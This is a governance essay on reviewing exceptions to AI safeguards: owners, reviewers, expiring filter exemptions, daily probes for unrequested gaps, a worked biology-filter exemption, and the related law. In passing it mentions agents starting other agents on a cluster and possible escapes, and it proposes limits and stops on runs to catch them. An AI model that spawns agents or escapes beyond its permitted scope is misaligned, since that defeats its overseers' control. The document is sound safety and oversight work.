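The danger is that a screen passes a harmful change that a full review would have stopped. If this happens once in 1,000 screens, then at thirty screens a day it happens about once every 33 working days. Each screen saves 80 minutes, or 40 hours a day for all thirty, so screening saves roughly 1,330 hours between mistakes. It is therefore worthwhile if the average mistake does less harm than losing 1,330 hours of work. A chatbot that is curt with people for an afternoon probably does less harm than that, but a missing biology filter could do far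 more, and no amount of saved time would make up for helping someone carry out an attack.

Reviewers should sort requests by the worst plausible result, not the most likely one. A request should get a full review if the change would weaken a safeguard, give a model or a person access to something new, or be hard to undo within an hour.

The reviewers could spend nine of their remaining ten hours giving full reviews to six screened requests chosen at random, a fifth of the day's total. This would catch about one wrong screen in five, possibly after the change had gone live. Over 250 working days the reviewers would check 1,500 screens and should find one or two mistakes. If they found fifteen, they would know that the true error rate was nearer one in 100.

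Some changes shouldn't wait even ten minutes for review. OpenAI's staff edited GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce harm that was already happening. A sensible rule would let staff restore a safeguard or an earlier version at once and have a reviewer check the change the next morning.

### Owners and reviewers

An accountable owner needs authority, information and a successor. The Nimrod team leader could not opt out of his savings target, the shuttle programme's manager did not know about the launch constraint, and no one on the night shift took over from Piper Alpha's permit holder.

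A drill would show whether the owner has the authority to switch off a feature better than a job description would. In the drill, an engineer reports a fault in a profitable feature at 3 am, and an observer records how long the owner takes to switch it off and whom they call first. An owner who calls two vice-presidents for permission does not really have that authority. The owner should also get the same alerts as the reviewers, because a monthly summary would arrive too late.

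Staff at AI companies change jobs often, so an exception can easily outlast its owner's time in the job. Software could end any exception whose owner has left unless a named successor has accepted it. The successor should review each exception afresh, as a new military duty holder should do with existing risks.

The reviewer must not be responsible for meeting the schedule, but this can conflict with the need for expertise, because the people best able to predict the effect of a training change often work on the team that wants it. The US Navy deals with this by keeping technical experts in a separate organisation. A smaller AI company could borrow researchers from other projects as reviewers for six months and have the head of safety set their pay for that period. This would only partly solve the problem, because the reviewers would know they were returning to their projects.

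### Expiry and unrequested exceptions

A paper permit to open a pipe can expire while the pipe is still open. In software, the record of an exception can also control the safeguard. A filter can check the exemption's expiry date on every request and apply again once that date has passed, so nobody has to remember to turn it back on.

Teams will ask for longer passes or renew them out of habit, so a company should cap how long a pass can last and send repeated renewals to someone more senior. Expiry is also much less useful for model weights, because other models may already have learned from a model by the time the company withdraws it.

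None of this would have found Anthropic's missing filters, because nobody had requested an exception, so someone also has to look for gaps from the outside. A program could send each filter a harmless message written to trigger it, every day and from every type of account. If the message gets through on an account with no approved exemption, the program has found an exception that nobody requested. A test like this on the contractor platforms would probably have revealed the gap within a day, but it only works on routes the company knows about.

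The people looking for gaps in safeguards also have to want to find them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which described "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge alongside formal compliance. A team that finds a gap in its own safeguards creates more work for itself and embarrasses its managers, so someone outside the team should do the search.

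### One exception from request to closure

Suppose a company requires its biology filter to run for everyone outside the company. Twelve testers at an outside firm need to find out what the model can do without the filter.

On Thursday the evaluation manager asks to lift the filter for twelve named accounts, on one version of the model, from Monday morning until 6 pm on Friday. In the request, the manager explains why the test can't work with the filter on and estimates that each tester will send 200 messages a day.

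A reviewer from the safeguards team, who has no part in the release, first asks whether company staff could run the test on an isolated machine. They could, but the company wants an outside opinion. The reviewer then notices that the filter both blocks messages and logs them, and that the testers only need the blocking to stop. Three of the twelve accounts also have an earlier exemption that lets the model search the web. The two exemptions together would be riskier than either alone, so the reviewer will approve the new one only if the earlier one ends.

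As the other compensating measure, a biologist reads every flagged conversation the same day. If the filter flags one message in ten, the biologist has 240 to read each day, which takes four hours at a minute each. Before the test can start, the manager has to find a biologist with four free hours a day. The director of evaluations then accepts the risk by name and appoints a deputy for the nights.

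On Monday an engineer sends the same harmless trigger message from a listed account and an unlisted one. The first gets through and appears in the log, and the filter blocks the second.

A thirteenth tester joins on Wednesday. The manager asks to add the tester, and the reviewer approves the request in twenty minutes. Sharing a colleague's account would have taken a minute, but the log would not have shown who had asked what. That night one account sends 3,000 messages. The deputy suspends it without asking anyone, and learns in the morning that the tester had left a script running. The director restores the account with a daily limit.

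At 6 pm on Friday the exemption expires. The engineer repeats Monday's test on all thirteen accounts, and one message gets through because a second server still has the old setting. The engineer clears that setting at 6:25. The record shows that the exemption ran 25 minutes over on one account and that the tester sent nothing in that time. The fault in the server gets its own owner and deadline, and the director closes the exception.

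Most of the cost is the biologist's 20 hours. The review itself took perhaps two.

### The case against borrowing these controls

One objection is that AI behaviour is too unpredictable for review to mean much. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not simply because it passed its tests. They argue that most work on safety cases for advanced AI relies too heavily on testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong. They also report that another researcher, Greenblatt, criticises safety cases for having bad "epistemic effects" and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A reviewer who reads only a well-written argument for a change could come away more confident than the evidence justifies.

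Feakins and colleagues propose borrowing more from high-hazard industries by collecting evidence on risk from the start of development until the model's retirement. That would help with weights but not make a model as predictable as a pipe. The objection is much weaker for the filter example, where nearly every decision was about people, accounts and dates.

The second difficulty is the number of changes. If AI systems write most changes and 400 requests arrive each day, sorting them the same way would take 200 hours a day, or 34 reviewers. A company could let a model do the screening, but that model may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the change. Random human checks would matter more as models screened a larger share of the changes.

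Speed is probably the hardest problem. If 700 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 84,000 actions in the ten minutes an owner might need to wake up and read an alert. No owner can approve or stop each action at that speed, so owners have to set limits in advance and answer for whether those limits were reasonable. For example, a limit might require a run to stop if any agent contacts an unlisted address. A system such as OpenAI's Control Room could then stop the run.

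Kierans and colleagues describe three views on how far lessons from other industries apply to AI. The first is that existing control structures need only minor adjustment. The second, based on trials by Rismani and colleagues, is that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices find problems in machine learning but work only with continuous monitoring after release. The third is that each type of harm needs its own mix of tools. The cases in the table fit the third view best. Exception review suits a filter or an account much as it suits a tank alarm, but for new weights it can only supplement testing, staged release and monitoring.

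### Normal accidents and high reliability

A deeper objection is that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

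He also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control and set procedures because there is no time for discussion, but complex ones need people on the spot who can work out what is happening. An organisation can't fully do both. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add parts that can interact. The contractor filters are a small example, because the flag that disabled them was a way of managing a safeguard.

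Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied this theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They argued that AI systems are already complex and will become tightly coupled as they interact directly with each other, making a normal accident only a matter of time. Agents that start other agents, as one did on Anthropic's cluster, are an early form of this interaction.

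The main reply comes from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control from the 1980s. These organisations had far fewer accidents than seemed likely given their work. People trained constantly, reported small faults and, at busy times, let whoever knew most make the decisions. On a carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew could halt flight operations without asking a superior. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that people and AI systems working together in high-risk settings need to function as this kind of organisation.

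Neither theory is easy to test. A supporter of Perrow can always say that a safe plant hasn't run for long enough, while the Berkeley group chose organisations that were already doing well. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents and thought that Perrow's theory explained them better, although there had been no accidental nuclear explosion.

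AI companies also lack some of the carriers' advantages. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times, and a new type of aircraft arrives every decade or so. An AI company may release several models in a year, and its staff have little time to learn how each one fails.

Both theories are still useful here. Practice on the carriers suggests that one owner should authorise a risky change but many people should be able to stop it. If stopping a run loses a day of computing time and missing an escape compromises another company's security, false alarms are the less harmful mistake. Perrow's theory supports looser coupling through delays between release stages, limits on how many agents can run together, and networks closed by default. These measures give people time to react to faults nobody predicted.

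### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 calculations to train a model, with stricter duties for those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

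This gives a company's own baseline rule legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to keep the rule vague. A written exception procedure would protect the company better than vagueness. A company that follows such a procedure when it lifts a filter still complies with its framework, while one with a strict rule and no procedure has to break the rule or pretend nothing changed.

Large developers must also give staff who work on risk an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, with monthly updates to whoever made the report. They must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These duties fall on the company rather than a named person.

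The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not signed and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen expected enforcement to begin in August 2026.

The code is more specific than SB 53 about changes. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, says that companies must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for accepting its risks. The examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for producing answers, and new uses. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish a full risk assessment before putting the change on the market.

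That is exception review in advance, at least for changes the company regards as material. A company that expects users to barely notice an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may decide not to assess it. The contractor filters would have escaped review too, because the duty to update a report depends on the company learning of the problem.

As a trigger for assessment, the code mentions a material change in a model's use or integrations, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the example of a change that would "materially increase risk". Under OpenAI's wording, somebody has to judge the risk before deciding whether to assess it. Similarly, NASA's local officials can avoid a waiver by finding that a change adds no risk.

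The code also describes a way to divide responsibility. Companies can comply by making senior executives in areas such as research or product development own the risks, and having an executive who is not responsible for those areas monitor risk management. This separates the owner from the reviewer, although the measure does not give the reviewer a veto. OpenAI's public framework does not name an executive for either role. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for following the Californian law and another for following the European code, with the second company's board overseeing risk in Europe.

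The code also requires a company that omits any of certain listed security measures to put in an alternative that achieves the same goal, which amounts to a compensating measure. At least once a year, the company must assess whether it has followed its own framework and list any failures and the reasons for them. The list helps a regulator look for patterns, but most exceptions will have ended or become permanent by the time it is written.

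President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

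Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the accord leaves it until later to write these steps into law, although Congress is considering a bill with similar principles. The board committee must make sure that somebody fixes any problems found, but a committee is not an accountable owner. The four layers also don't specifically require anyone to review a change before it takes effect.

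The companies could still add a standard, no longer than half a page, requiring a reviewer, a named owner and an end date whenever someone switches off a safeguard. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.
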